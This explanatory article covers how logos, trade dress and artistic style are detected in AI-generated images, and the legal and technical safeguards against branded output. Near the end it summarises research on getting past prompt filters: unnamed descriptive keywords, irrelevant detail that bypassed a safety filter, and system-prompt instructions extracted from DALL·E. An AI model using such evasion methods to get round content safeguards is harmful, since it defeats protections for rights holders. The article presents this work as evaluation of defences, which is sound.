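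Cropping may help, since removing the background raised the VLMs' accuracy by 21 percentage points across all the subjects in the study, which also included animals, flags and chessboards. Typing the brand's name onto the image lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, so a brand name elsewhere on a mock-up could make the VLM less accurate about the logo. All five VLMs date from 2025 and newer ones may count better, but a studio can easily test its own VLM with a four-striped shoe.

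### Commercial logo-detection services

Businesses that don't want to run their own detector can pay for one. Google Cloud's *Detect logos* describes a service that finds "popular product logos". A customer sends an image, and the service returns each logo's name, a score and the corners of a box around it. In Google's example, its own logo scores 0.98. Microsoft's *Brand detection* describes a similar service that checks images against a database of thousands of global corporate logos, including popular consumer electronics and clothing brands.

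Neither description gives an error rate. The score attached to each result can't be used as one, because it ranks the software's confidence in a single match. A score of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of such matches are correct, and the scores don't account for logos the service missed. Google also doesn't list the brands it covers, so a customer who gets no result can't tell whether the service looked for a particular brand.

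Both companies designed these services to find real logos in photographs. Microsoft suggests using its service to learn which brands are popular on social media or common in product placement. Missing a small brand hardly matters for that purpose, but a designer who relies on the service to check a new logo could be sued by that brand's owner. Even 10,000 logos would be 0.2% of the 5 million brands that Liang and colleagues mention.

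Customers can measure the service's error rates by sending it a few hundred of their own images that people have already checked, including some with logos of regional competitors.

Microsoft suggests that customers train their own detector for brands missing from its database. However, *What is Custom Vision?* says that support for existing customers of Custom Vision, Microsoft's tool for this, will end on 25 September 2028, and recommends other ways to train a model. Microsoft will retire its Image Analysis service on the same day, after which calls to it will return an error.

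## Searching registers for the closest existing mark

A register search compares a new design with a database of existing marks and lists the closest ones. Unlike a brand recogniser, which can only name logos it was trained on, it can find obscure marks such as a regional brewery's badge. Adding a new mark takes only one more database entry.

### From a picture to a shortlist

A typical search has five steps:

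1. Isolate the design by cropping it out of the mock-up and removing the background.
2. Compute an embedding of the crop, with the same network that produced the embeddings in the database.
3. Measure how similar it is to every stored embedding and sort the results.
4. Keep the results above a threshold, or simply the first 50 or so.
5. Have a person look through the shortlist.

The usual measure is again cosine similarity, which in symbols is Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²) for embeddings *a* and *b*.

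Lettering causes much of the trouble at the first step. Vesnin, Levshun and Chechulin (2023), in *Trademark Similarity Evaluation Using a Combination of ViT and Local Features*, found that a logo's text made the search return marks with a similar font or layout but a different drawing. Bui-Minh, Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Efficient Method for Trademark Image Retrieval*, trained a search model on records from Vietnam's trademark office and removed the text first. When the removal failed on one test logo and left red capitals in the picture, only 4 of the first 10 results were right, and 5 were completely wrong. The words still matter legally, so someone has to search for them separately.

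Most networks take small square images, and squashing a wide logo to fit changes its shape. For most of the networks that Vesnin and colleagues tested, shrinking the logo and adding borders to fill the square worked better than squashing or cropping it.

Two marks may share only one element, such as a rooster inside otherwise different badges, and an embedding of the whole badge can miss this. Vesnin and colleagues therefore also matched small distinctive points, such as corners, between images. Bui-Minh and colleagues found a related problem in training. An examiner may judge mark A similar to B because both contain a rooster, and B similar to C because both contain a shield, although A and C have nothing in common. Training that pulls the embeddings of each similar pair to the same point also pulls A and C together. Bui-Minh and colleagues changed the training to stop pulling once a pair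 was fairly close, and the model then found many more of the similar pairs.

Thresholds don't carry over from one tool to another. Bui-Minh and colleagues report a score equal to 1 minus the distance between two embeddings, each scaled to a magnitude of 1. For such embeddings,

distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

A pair at distance 1 therefore scores 0 on their scale but has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Even within one tool, there may be no good threshold, because Vesnin and colleagues sometimes measured almost the same distance for similar marks as for dissimilar ones. Keeping the first 50 results avoids choosing a threshold, but it returns 50 marks even when nothing on the register is close.

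### Why large registers produce false hits

A tool can make very few mistakes per comparison and still return a false hit on almost every search. The expected number is

false hits per search = images on the register × false match rate

With 3 million registered images and one false match per million comparisons, each search returns three false matches on average. If the false matches are independent, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95%. A studio that checks 200 designs would have about 600 false matches to review, even if none of the designs conflicts with a registered mark.

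Published search models have false-match rates far above one per million. Bui-Minh and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of marks that an examiner had judged similar and pairs that merely showed the same kind of object. The model found 70.8% of the similar pairs when the threshold let through 5% of the dissimilar ones, and 77.7% when it let through 10%. The table shows what different false-match rates would mean for 3 million images and for 1.1 million, roughly the number of marks with images on the UK register.

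| False match rate | False hits, 1.1 million images | False hits, 3 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million | 1.1 | 3 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 11 | 30 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 55,000 | 150,000 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since two marks that both show chickens are harder to tell apart than two random marks. Still, Bui-Minh and colleagues expect an examiner using the 5% setting to get tens of thousands of results, and they recommend further filters.

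A supplier who advertises one false match per million should be able to show a test of about 3 million unrelated pairs with no false matches, because such a test of *n* pairs shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

Sorting the results makes a long list more manageable. Bui-Minh and colleagues searched 521 images of poultry, nine of which an examiner had cited as similar to the query. Six of the nine appeared in the first 30 results, and all nine in the first 60. This is a single example, so other searches may go worse.

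### Design codes and image search at the official registers

Before image search, people looked for similar drawings by code. USPTO's *Design search codes* explains that each code has three pairs of digits, which run from broad to narrow. A croissant falls under foodstuffs, then baked goods, then croissants. The searcher picks the most prominent part of the design, finds its code and looks through the marks with that code. Many other offices use the Vienna Classification, an international scheme with 29 categories and 1,771 sections.

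Design codes let a person see why two marks came up together. But Bui-Minh and colleagues point out that different examiners may give the same image different codes, and that a code search doesn't sort its results by similarity. According to USPTO's *Trademarks introduces AI features to make your experience easier* (2026), the agency's Class ACT tool now does some of the coding by assigning design codes to new applications, and image search opened as a trial feature on 2 April 2026.

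The European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) runs TMview, a free database of marks from many countries. TMview's image search was extended to the US, Chinese, Japanese and Korean offices, according to an EUIPO notice reposted by ciplawyer.cn (2023). EUIPO's *Paraguay joins TMview* reports that the whole database held over 136 million marks by December 2025. The World Intellectual Property Organization and the UK Intellectual Property Office describe their own searches in *Global Brand Database* and *Check if you could register your trade mark tool*, respectively.

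| Tool | What it covers | How image search works | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO trademark search | Marks in the US federal database | Log in and upload an image | Trial feature; supplements a full clearance search |
| UK IPO checking tool | About 3 million UK marks | Upload an image, text and a choice of goods | Guidance only; an examiner decides any application |
| TMview | Over 136 million marks from 81 offices | Upload an image | Image search covers only the marks that have images |
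| Global Brand Database | WIPO's own collections and those of participating offices | Upload an image and choose a search strategy | Some offices send updates late; no automated searches |

USPTO's *Trademark search system updates* recommends using both image search and design codes because they may find different marks. Image search can also help users choose codes. The EUIPO's eSearch plus suggests Vienna design codes for an uploaded picture, according to IP Helpdesk's *New Image Recognition Technology in Design and Trade Mark Search* (2020).

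WIPO lets users search its trademark database by concept, shape, colour or a combination of these, and restrict the results to certain countries or classes of goods. It doesn't keep uploaded images, which matters to a business with an unreleased logo. But its terms forbid automatic querying, so a company that builds a logo generator can't connect it to the database to check every output. The company would need its own copy of register data or a supplier that has one.

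The UK tool is the best documented of the four. It computes image embeddings with SigLIP, an existing Google image model, and compares them with a database that it updates every night. A separate program checks the words for approximate matches. If the picture shows something that can be described, the tool prompts the user for a description and offers a second list of results, filtered by Vienna descriptions. It receives about 3,000 visits a month, compared with about 14,400 trademark applications.

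### Results on the METU dataset

*A Large-scale Dataset and Benchmark for Similar Trademark Retrieval* (2017) introduced the benchmark that researchers have mostly used to test trademark search, a collection from the Middle East Technical University (METU) in Turkey. The collection has over 900,000 unlabelled marks and 417 labelled ones, which are sorted into 35 groups of similar marks. To test a search method, researchers mix the labelled marks in with the rest, search for each one in turn, and record where the other members of its group appear in the results.

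One common measure is the normalized average rank:

NAR = (Σ *Rᵢ* − *n*(*n* + 1)/2) / (*N* × *n*)

Here *N* is the number of images, *n* is the number of similar marks to find, and *Rᵢ* is the position of the *i*-th one in the search results. A perfect search scores 0 and a random one about 0.5. The best score has fallen from 0.062 in the 2017 benchmark to 0.0169 in Bui-Minh and colleagues' work.

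A score of 0.0169 still corresponds to an average position of about 15,500, and nobody reads that far. But a single badly ranked mark can produce such an average. If ten of eleven similar marks take the first ten places and the last comes 170,000th, the score is about 0.017, although a person would have found nearly all of them on the first page.

A second measure, mean average precision, uses only the first 100 results. For each query, it adds up the precision at every position where a similar mark appears and divides the sum by the total number of similar marks. If a query has two similar marks, ranked first and fourth, its score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 75 out of 100.

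In *Component-based Attention for Large-scale Trademark Retrieval* (2018), cropping each query to its drawing raised one network's score from 19.3 to 27.3, which supports isolating the design before searching. Later gains were smaller. *Learning Regional Attention over Multi-resolution Deep Convolutional Features for Trademark Retrieval* (2021) reached 31.0, and Vesnin and colleagues reached 31.23 two years later. Bui-Minh and colleagues didn't report this measure, and they acknowledge that their model ranks the top results less well than some earlier models do. That weakness matters more to a designer who glances at the first page of results than to an examiner who has to find every conflict.

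Vesnin and colleagues noticed that some results marked as errors looked similar to the query but weren't in its labelled group, so the scores may be slightly too low. The benchmark also consists of trademark images, so it provides little evidence of performance on a logo wrapped around a generated bottle.

### Machine similarity and examiners' decisions

A trademark examiner who objects to an application often cites earlier marks that it resembles. The UK IPO uses these citations to test whether software finds the marks that a professional would worry about. It measures how often a cited mark appears in the first 5 results, which fill the search tool's first page, and in the first 50. It has not published the hit rates, so an applicant who sees no similar marks on the first page can't tell how reliable that result is.

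Bui-Minh and colleagues also used citations for training, which gave them about 500,000 pairs of marks treated as similar, without anyone labelling images by hand. Some of these pairs look nothing alike, because an examiner may have cited a mark for its words. Image software should not be expected to match pairs like these, so the 70.8% may understate how well the model finds similar pictures.

A deeper difficulty is that examiners may be inconsistent. *Trademark Law's View of the Image* used machine learning to study the USPTO's decisions on image marks and found that the office routinely refuses marks as too similar to a registered one after allowing others that were even closer to it. Software trained to agree with these decisions would learn the same inconsistency. Rebecca Tushnet's blog post *INTA report on AI and likely confusion analysis* (2026), about a report from the International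 Trademark Association (INTA), relays a panellist's point that there is no truly objective measure of a right or consistent decision. Using a machine could therefore reduce complaints about inconsistency without improving the outcomes.

### CopyJudge and the copyright test

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, go further than a distance between embeddings and imitate the steps of a copyright court. US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", and one way to decide is to break the works into elements, set aside what copyright doesn't protect and compare the rest. CopyJudge does this with several VLMs:

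1. One VLM describes both images in parts, such as composition, theme and colours.
2. Another removes unprotected elements, such as common patterns and functional features.
3. Three more VLMs compare what is left. Each gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence and a reason, after being shown examples that people have scored.
4. Each receives the others' answers and may change its score. This continues until the scores are close together, up to five rounds.
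5. A final VLM combines the answers into one score, and CopyJudge reports infringement if that score is above a threshold.

The researchers tested it on 4,000 pairs of real and generated images that people had scored from 0 to 5 for similarity, counting 4 or more as infringement. They also chose 60 images of cartoon characters and 60 based on artworks, and half of each set were close copies. The table gives accuracy, then F1, in percent. PDF-Emb is a copy detector trained on 36,000 pairs from the same source as the 4,000 test pairs.

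| Method | Scored pairs | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 27 / 42 | 52 / 67 | 50 / 67 |
| SSCD embeddings | 44 / 44 | 58 / 71 | 90 / 90 |
| PDF-Emb | 80 / 57 | 62 / 72 | 82 / 81 |
| CopyJudge | 76 / 51 | 92 / 91 | 93 / 93 |

Pixel distance did about as well on the scored pairs as flagging every pair would. That implies about 27% of the pairs were close copies, so a program that flagged none would have been right about 73% of the time. CopyJudge's accuracy of 76% is only slightly higher. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it found about 510 of roughly 1,070 close copies and wrongly flagged about 410 other pairs.

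It did much better on the cartoon characters, where it got 55 of 60 right against 37 for the next best method. On artworks it beat SSCD by only two images. The researchers picked these images themselves, which probably left out many of the borderline cases.

The debate contributed less than its prominence suggests. On 200 of the scored pairs, a single VLM had an F1 of 42.4%. Adding only the debate raised this to 43.5%, adding only the human-scored examples raised it to 48.4%, and using everything together raised it to 51.7%. A studio building something similar might do better to spend its effort on good examples.

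Adapting CopyJudge to assess confusion between marks would require changes beyond the wording of its prompts, mostly to its second step, which filters out common elements. Copyright law disregards such elements, but a combination of them can be a strong trademark. In the Thatchers case, filtering out the lemons and the yellow background as commonplace would have discarded much of what the Court of Appeal relied on. Trade dress would still need a filter for functional features.

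The comparison would have to include how the names sound and what they mean. It should also allow for shoppers who see the two products days apart and remember the first one imperfectly, whereas CopyJudge gives its VLMs both images at once. The human examples would need to be evidence of whether buyers mistook one seller for the other, instead of ratings of how alike two pictures look. Such evidence is scarce, and Liu and colleagues name the shortage of labelled data as a limitation of the copyright version.

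### What a similarity score leaves out

INTA's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* finds four elements in almost all versions of the confusion test, and visual similarity is only part of one of them. Reichert, in *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont*, used a language model to extract findings from about 4,000 decisions of the USPTO's trademark tribunal. The official test has thirteen factors, but Reichert concludes that in practice only the similarity of the marks and the relatedness of the goods decide cases. If that is right, an image search gives no information about one of the two deciding factors, the relatedness of the goods.

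Software can add some of the missing information by filtering by class of goods or by country, which shortens the list considerably. If only a tenth of 3 million marks covered related goods, the three expected false hits would drop to 0.3. The EUIPO's screening tool goes further by comparing the applicant's goods with those of earlier marks term by term, though a lawyer who tried the tool expressed reservations about that comparison in National Law Review.

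Filters also remove real conflicts. A search limited to drinks might miss a famous clothing logo, even though UK law can protect such a mark against use on any goods. Dropping foreign registrations is reasonable for a product sold only in Britain, but the search needs repeating before the product is sold abroad.

Registers don't record how well buyers know a mark. A search can give the same similarity score of 0.8 to a household name and to the mark of a company that has barely started selling. It can also rank the mark that poses the greater legal risk far down the list. Thatchers, for example, won on its reputation although the trial judge had found the similarity low.

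Unregistered trade dress, such as the look of Taco Cabana's restaurants, doesn't appear in trademark search results. Design registers fill part of the gap. EUIPO's DesignView has offered image search across 76 offices since February 2026, with over 111 million images, according to *DesignView becomes the world's largest design image search engine* (2026). A bottle that was never registered as a design or a trademark won't appear in either kind of register, so a designer also has to look at what competitors have on the shelves.

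## Detecting packaging, product shape and style without a logo

A logo is a single mark in one place, but trade dress is a combination of features spread over a whole package or product. Many of those features are ordinary on their own, like the blue of a crisp packet, and others are useful, like a spout. Software has to recognise the combination without treating its common parts as evidence of a brand.

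Most published tests do not cover packaging, product shape or artistic style. Hoag and colleagues, for example, included none of these, so a cola bottle recognisable only by its outline would not count towards their occurrence rates.

The Interline, a fashion technology publication, reported in 2025 that early versions of Midjourney often returned recognisable logos and "design signatures" from generic prompts for sneakers or handbags. It also described the MetaBirkins case, in which Hermès won a trademark claim over digital collectibles that reworked the silhouette of its Birkin bag.

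### Drawing boxes around trade dress

Trade dress accounted for 37% of the boxes that people drew for Malarz and colleagues, and logos or lettering accounted for the rest. Labeling trade dress separately could help a designer, because painting out a badge is easy but changing a car's grille means redesigning its front.

Bounding boxes suit some kinds of trade dress better than others. A grille has clear edges, but a colour scheme or silhouette may take up the whole product, and then the box shows the detector where the product is but not what makes it distinctive.

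The YOLO detectors trained on these boxes reach a mean average precision of 0.85, which falls to 0.70 when averaged over stricter overlap requirements. Malarz and colleagues did not publish separate scores for the three labels, so the detectors could score much lower than 0.85 on trade dress. For example, scores of 0.95 for logos, 0.95 for lettering and 0.65 for trade dress would average 0.85.

The researchers write that the detectors were precise on logos but struggled with trade dress in varied scenes. That is plausible, but without separate scores the size of the gap is unknown. The detectors' poor result against the VLM on the larger test set doesn't show it either, because that test also combined all three kinds of feature.

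### The BMW test

Malarz and colleagues tested the VLM on trade dress more directly. They took 99 generated images of BMWs, removed the round badges with software that fills in the gap, and asked the VLM to name the brand. It chose BMW every time, as it had with the badges in place. Its written reasoning for one BMW image included the double "kidney" grille and the headlights.

The VLM can therefore recognise a BMW from its bodywork alone. The sample is large enough to show that misses are rare on images like these, since a VLM that missed 3% of them would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 99 right.

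But the VLM chose from the benchmark's fixed list, which has only three car brands. It never had to tell a BMW from a car by a maker outside the list. All 99 images showed BMWs, so a VLM that labelled every car a BMW would have done just as well.

Malarz and colleagues measured false alarms on 1,200 brand-free images that came from generic prompts and were not designed to resemble any particular brand. A fuller test would add look-alikes, such as invented cars with a split grille. The BMW is also an unusually easy case, since its grille is famous enough to have a nickname.

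Recognition doesn't settle whether the law protects the grille, which also depends on secondary meaning and functionality.

### Which features make a cola bottle a Coke bottle?

Suppose a new drinks company asks a generator for a cola in a glass bottle. The result has a red cap, fluted sides and an hourglass outline, and a VLM identifies it as Coca-Cola. The company can safely keep features common to all colas, but it needs to know which features are distinctive to one seller.

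The designer first looks at rival colas. Nearly all are brown, and many come in clear glass, so those features are conventions of the category. That leaves the cap, the flutes and the outline.

Removing each feature in turn and checking whether the VLM still names the brand can miss features that identify it. In the BMW test, the VLM recognised the cars without the badge, though the badge plainly identifies BMW too. When several features identify the same brand, removing any one of them may have little effect on the VLM's answer.

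The designer should therefore also start with a plain bottle of brown cola, with straight, smooth sides and a silver cap, and add the features one at a time. The table uses invented results for 20 images of each version. The VLM names Coca-Cola in 19 of the 20 original images and 6 of the 20 plain ones.

| Feature | Named after removing only this feature | Named after adding only this feature to the plain bottle |
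|---|---|---|
| Red cap | 19 | 8 |
| Fluted sides | 17 | 9 |
| Hourglass outline | 16 | 15 |

Adding features shows that the hourglass outline alone is enough to bring the brand to mind, although removing them suggests that no feature matters much. The red cap and the flutes each have little effect alone, since 8 or 9 out of 20 could differ from 6 by chance. Together they give 16, which is the result for the original bottle without its outline, since only those two features remain. A combination can therefore identify a seller even if each part looks conventional, as the whole lemon cider label did for Thatchers.

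A VLM may associate any cola with the best-known one, so only the increase above the 6 plain bottles reflects the design. In this example, the company would drop both the outline and the flutes. It could keep the red cap, unless it also planned a red label, which would need its own test.

The designer should repeat the test with people who buy cola, because a VLM's associations may differ from theirs. The results would still measure only recognition. The outline is the strongest cue in this example, even though the EU's General Court refused to register it without fluting. The narrow middle might also make a bottle easier to hold, which would raise the question of whether the shape is functional.

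### Measuring style

A measure of artistic style has to ignore what a picture shows, since a portrait and a landscape can share a style. Early measures did this with a Gram matrix, a table of how often pairs of visual features occur together:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *F*ᵢ(*p*) × *F*ⱼ(*p*)

Here *F*ᵢ(*p*) is how strongly feature *i*, such as a rough texture, appears at position *p*, and the sum runs over all positions. The result shows whether features such as rough texture and dark blue tend to appear together, but not where. *DiffSim* (2024) describes how later work moved to networks trained to recognise style, and proposes using an existing diffusion model without further training.

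The most widely used trained measure is the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), which Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, built in four steps:

1. They searched the captions of 12 million web images for 5,600 names of artists, movements and media.
2. They dropped very common terms such as "photograph" and merged near-duplicates, which left 511,921 images with 3,840 style tags.
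3. They trained a network, starting from CLIP, to give images similar embeddings if they shared a tag.
4. They also trained it to give similar embeddings to flipped, rotated and resized versions of the same image. They left out blurred and recoloured versions, because blur and colour are part of style.

They tested it on about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists, treating each artist as a separate style. The table shows how often a search found another work by the same artist.

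| Measure | Closest match is by the same artist | Same artist among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 26% | 53% |
| SSCD (copy detection) | 36% | 62% |
| CLIP | 59% | 83% |
| CSD | 65% | 86% |

Random guessing would find the right artist about 0.09% of the time, so CSD captures a good deal about style. But its closest match was by a different artist more than a third of the time, and CLIP already achieved most of CSD's performance.

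Somepalli and colleagues then asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for paintings in the style of 96 artists and compared each image with the average embedding of that artist's work. The Seurat imitations scored high, but those of Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary painter whose name was popular in prompts, scored low. The researchers later learned of a report that his work had been left out of that model's training data. Midjourney and an earlier version of Stable Diffusion did imitate him. After inspecting the images, the researchers suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present.

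Those thresholds don't hold for every artist. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, proposed a simple check on any set of artists:

gap = typical similarity among an artist's own works − highest typical similarity to another artist's works

"Typical" means the median. For the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai, the gap was 0.449 − 0.534, or −0.085, because his works were closer to Tōshūsai Sharaku's than to each other. The gap was negative for 20 of 89 artists.

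The problem also occurs in generated images. Frochte asked four image generators to imitate several artists. The intended artist scored highest in 88 of 95 images for four artists with a positive gap, but in only 1 of 92 for four with a negative gap. A designer who relied on the score would often identify the wrong artist.

Frochte's data also cast doubt on the 0.5 threshold, below which an artist's style is meant to be considered absent. Two works by the illustrator Gustave Doré typically score only 0.263 against each other. A work scores higher against the artist's average, roughly the square root of that figure, but this is still only about 0.51, so a genuine Doré would barely pass the threshold.

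Choosing better reference works helped, as did lowering the scores of images that resemble almost everything. Neither change was enough to separate artists from the same tradition, and three other networks had the same difficulty.

The check could be useful for packaging because it doesn't depend on comparing artists. If a tea company's boxes are closer to a rival's than to each other, the measure can't separate the company's look from the category's. But CSD wasn't trained on packaging, and its standard input is the central square of a picture, so a close crop of a bottle three times as tall as it is wide would lose two-thirds of its height. Training on flipped and rotated images probably also makes CSD less sensitive to layout, which can be an important part of a package's look.

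A VLM can score style too. The prompt in *Salvation Lies Within* (2026) tells the VLM to give a score from 0 to 10 based on brushstrokes, texture and colour, and to ignore whether the subjects match. Packaging needs a different prompt, because the shape of the object often identifies the brand.

Some copy detectors also try to distinguish copying a style from copying an image. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) adds a second threshold for this.

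### Style in copyright and trademark law

Copyright usually doesn't protect a general style, so an artist can object to a close copy of a painting but not to a new painting in the same style. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt relied on this distinction in October 2026 when they asked a court to dismiss a suit by EVOX Productions over about 104,000 car photographs. One of their arguments was that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

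Some artists have turned to trademark law instead, arguing that buyers recognise their style as a sign of who made the work. According to McCarthy on trademarks, a leading treatise, courts "have almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style. The treatise warns against letting trademark law intrude on copyright's territory. Since trademarks can last indefinitely, a trademark in a style could permanently stop other artists from working in it.

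In *Leigh v. Warner Bros.* (1998), a federal court in Georgia rejected a photographer's trademark claim over a photograph. The court held that the picture, even if it was an example of his distinctive style, identified him as an artist but did not identify any goods or services he sold.

The main case on the other side is *Chihuly v. Kaindl* (2006), which concerned glass sculptures made in series with common themes. A federal court in Washington State refused to dismiss the sculptor's trade dress claim and let him define the look more precisely later. The artists suing Midjourney relied on this case in a March 2024 brief, reproduced in Justia's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*. The *Chihuly* ruling only allowed the claim to continue, so it is limited support for protecting a style.

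### Andersen v. Stability AI

A group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and later added Runway as a defendant. Most of the case concerns copyright, but five of the artists (Sarah Andersen, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye, Karla Ortiz and Greg Rutkowski) also brought trade dress and false endorsement claims against Midjourney.

The five artists allege that Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, promoted a list of about 4,700 artists, including them, whose styles the product could imitate. They also allege that Midjourney displayed users' images made with artists' names in its online "showcase". They argue that users infringe their trade dress by generating images in the artists' styles, and that Midjourney is responsible because it controls the product and profits from the imitations.

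Each artist claims a particular combination of recurring visual elements and techniques. The brief quotes the Ninth Circuit's description of trade dress as a "composite tapestry of visual effects" and argues that the court should judge the combination as a whole. It also argues that the styles aren't functional, because artists have unlimited alternatives.

Midjourney asked the court to dismiss the claim, but Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in August 2024 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*).

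| Midjourney's argument | Judge Orrick's answer |
|---|---|
| The artists described their looks too broadly and did not identify "concrete elements" | Some descriptions were vague on their own, but they were sufficient together with the example images and the other allegations |
| Artistic styles are functional | Midjourney had ignored the Ninth Circuit's test and relied on unsuitable cases |
| The artists had not properly alleged secondary meaning | They had, and evidence of deliberate copying can help to prove it |
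| Courts don't protect style as a trademark | Earlier cases did not readily fit these allegations, so the question needed a full record |
| Midjourney doesn't control what users make | Building the model into the product and promoting artists' names were enough for the claim to continue |

The judge accepted that the artists could not own "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". Because he had to treat their factual allegations as true at this stage, the ruling doesn't establish that an artist's style can be trade dress. It also depends heavily on Midjourney's use of the artists' names, which would be missing if a designer got a similar style from a prompt that named no artist.

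The artists allege that CLIP, which helps turn a prompt into a picture, works as a "trade dress database". CLIP learns to match images with captions, so an artist's name in a prompt can steer the picture towards that artist's work. But it doesn't store a separate list of features for each artist's look, so the description is loose. The artists' experts will have to show what the model learned about each artist.

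In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Clarification or Reconsideration* (2024), the judge refused Midjourney's request to reconsider. He wrote that Midjourney could obtain the "concrete elements" of each artist's trade dress through discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, and then challenge the claim at summary judgment. A style score would not supply those elements, because a single number doesn't identify which features match. It also can't show that buyers associate a look with one artist.

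According to midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the court held in June 2025 that Midjourney did not have to hand over all of its training data for the artists' trade dress claim, because that claim calls for comparing the artists' works with Midjourney's outputs.

The trade dress and false endorsement claims are still pending. In September 2026 Judge Orrick scheduled a hearing for 29 September 2027 on summary judgment and on whether the case can proceed as a class action, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. He has not set a trial date, but he wrote that he does not expect to grant any more extensions.

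## Filters and other safeguards against branded output

A detector only reports a resemblance, so someone still has to change the image or keep it from the customer. Providers and deployers can intervene when choosing training data, when a prompt arrives, inside the model, while software turns a brief into a design, and after the image is generated. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey, sorts the technical protections into control over the exposure of information, limits on what a model generates, and attribution afterwards. Only the first two are relevant here, because attribution comes too late to stop a logo from appearing.

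### Before training

A developer can delete duplicate pictures, use only licensed ones, or filter out those that show brands.

Webster's comparison of two versions of Stable Diffusion suggests that deleting duplicate training images reduces near-exact copying. But thousands of different photographs of the same cola can are not duplicates, so they stay in the training data and the model learns the logo from them. Deleting duplicates therefore helps more with copyright than with trademarks.

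Licensed photographs can show logos too, which is why CommonCanvas, trained only on openly licensed pictures, could still draw famous characters.

Filtering training images targets the logo directly, but the filter has to be nearly perfect. Suppose 200,000 training images show a sportswear logo and a detector removes 99% of them. The remaining 2,000 are still about four times the 527 images that Verma and colleagues estimated a model needs to imitate a celebrity. Leaving fewer than 112, their lowest threshold, would require a detector that misses at most about one image in 1,800. Their study did not cover logos, so these figures are only a rough guide.

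A developer who filtered with the VLM that Malarz and colleagues chose as their judge would also discard about a fifth of the harmless images. Searching captions for brand names takes less computation but can miss logos. Jang and colleagues taught a model to reproduce a logo using images whose captions never mentioned it.

### Blocking names in the prompt

The simplest prompt filter refuses any prompt that contains a name on a list. This works badly for brand names that are also ordinary words, such as Apple, Puma and Monster, which are all among the twelve brands in the UNBRANDING benchmark. A filter that blocked "Apple" would refuse a request for an apple pie. Malarz and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to remove Emirates from a model, and had to use the label "emirates_airline" to avoid ambiguity.

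A language model can assess the whole sentence instead, but this requires an extra model call for every request. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, tested GPT-4 as a filter for six film and game characters. They submitted a one-line request for each character 50 times, and GPT-4 caught every one. The test measured recall, not how often the filter would block harmless prompts.

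Prompts that describe a character without naming it get past a name filter. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the two keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They also tested 50 characters on Playground v2.5, a downloadable model. Prompts with the character's name produced about 30 of the 50, and 60-word descriptions without the name produced 24. Prompts of 20 keywords produced more characters than the descriptions did when the researchers chose words that often appeared beside the character's name in the captions of LAION, a public training dataset.

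Misspelling names to get around a blocklist was a smaller problem, because the models usually failed to draw a character whose name had even a minor spelling mistake. When Hoag and colleagues added a long description to prompts that named a brand or character, the commercial systems refused those prompts about as often as before, although earlier researchers had bypassed Stable Diffusion's safety filter by adding irrelevant detail to a prompt.

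### Rewriting the prompt

A system can have a language model rewrite a prompt before it reaches the generator, instead of refusing the request. He et al. simulated DALL·E's prompt rewriting by giving GPT-4 instructions that people had extracted from the product. Rewriting cut the number of recognisable characters from about 30 to 14.

The rewritten prompt for "Mario" shows why rewriting didn't prevent more copies. It drops his name but describes a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, which is nearly everything that identifies him. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained, on average, 0.67 of its five strongest keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that didn't. Rewriting "Coke bottle" as "fluted glass bottle with a narrow waist" would have the same problem.

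A negative prompt can remove some of what is left. It changes the guidance formula by replacing the noise estimate without a prompt with one for something unwanted:

estimate used = estimate for unwanted thing + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate for unwanted thing)

When the guidance scale *w* is above 1, each step moves the image away from the unwanted content. The table shows how many of the 50 characters the detector from He and colleagues still found in Playground v2.5 images, averaged over three runs.

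| Negative prompt | User's prompt unchanged | Prompt rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten related keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

The combination also cut the count from 33 to fewer than 2 on SDXL, but only from 28 to 11 on a video model. It only slightly lowered the researchers' score for whether the picture still shows the general thing requested, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey.

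The second row matters to a provider because a general instruction to avoid copyrighted characters achieved nothing. The system has to know which character to avoid, and He and colleagues assumed that another component would supply the name. Listing every protected character is much less effective than naming the right one. Wang and colleagues tested SDXL with prompts that described Spider-Man without naming him, and 76.6% of the images resembled him. Putting all the protected characters' names in the negative prompt reduced this to 42.6%, while using only Spider-Man's name reduced it to 5.8%. A list of thousands of brands would probably work even less well.

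### The same methods on logos

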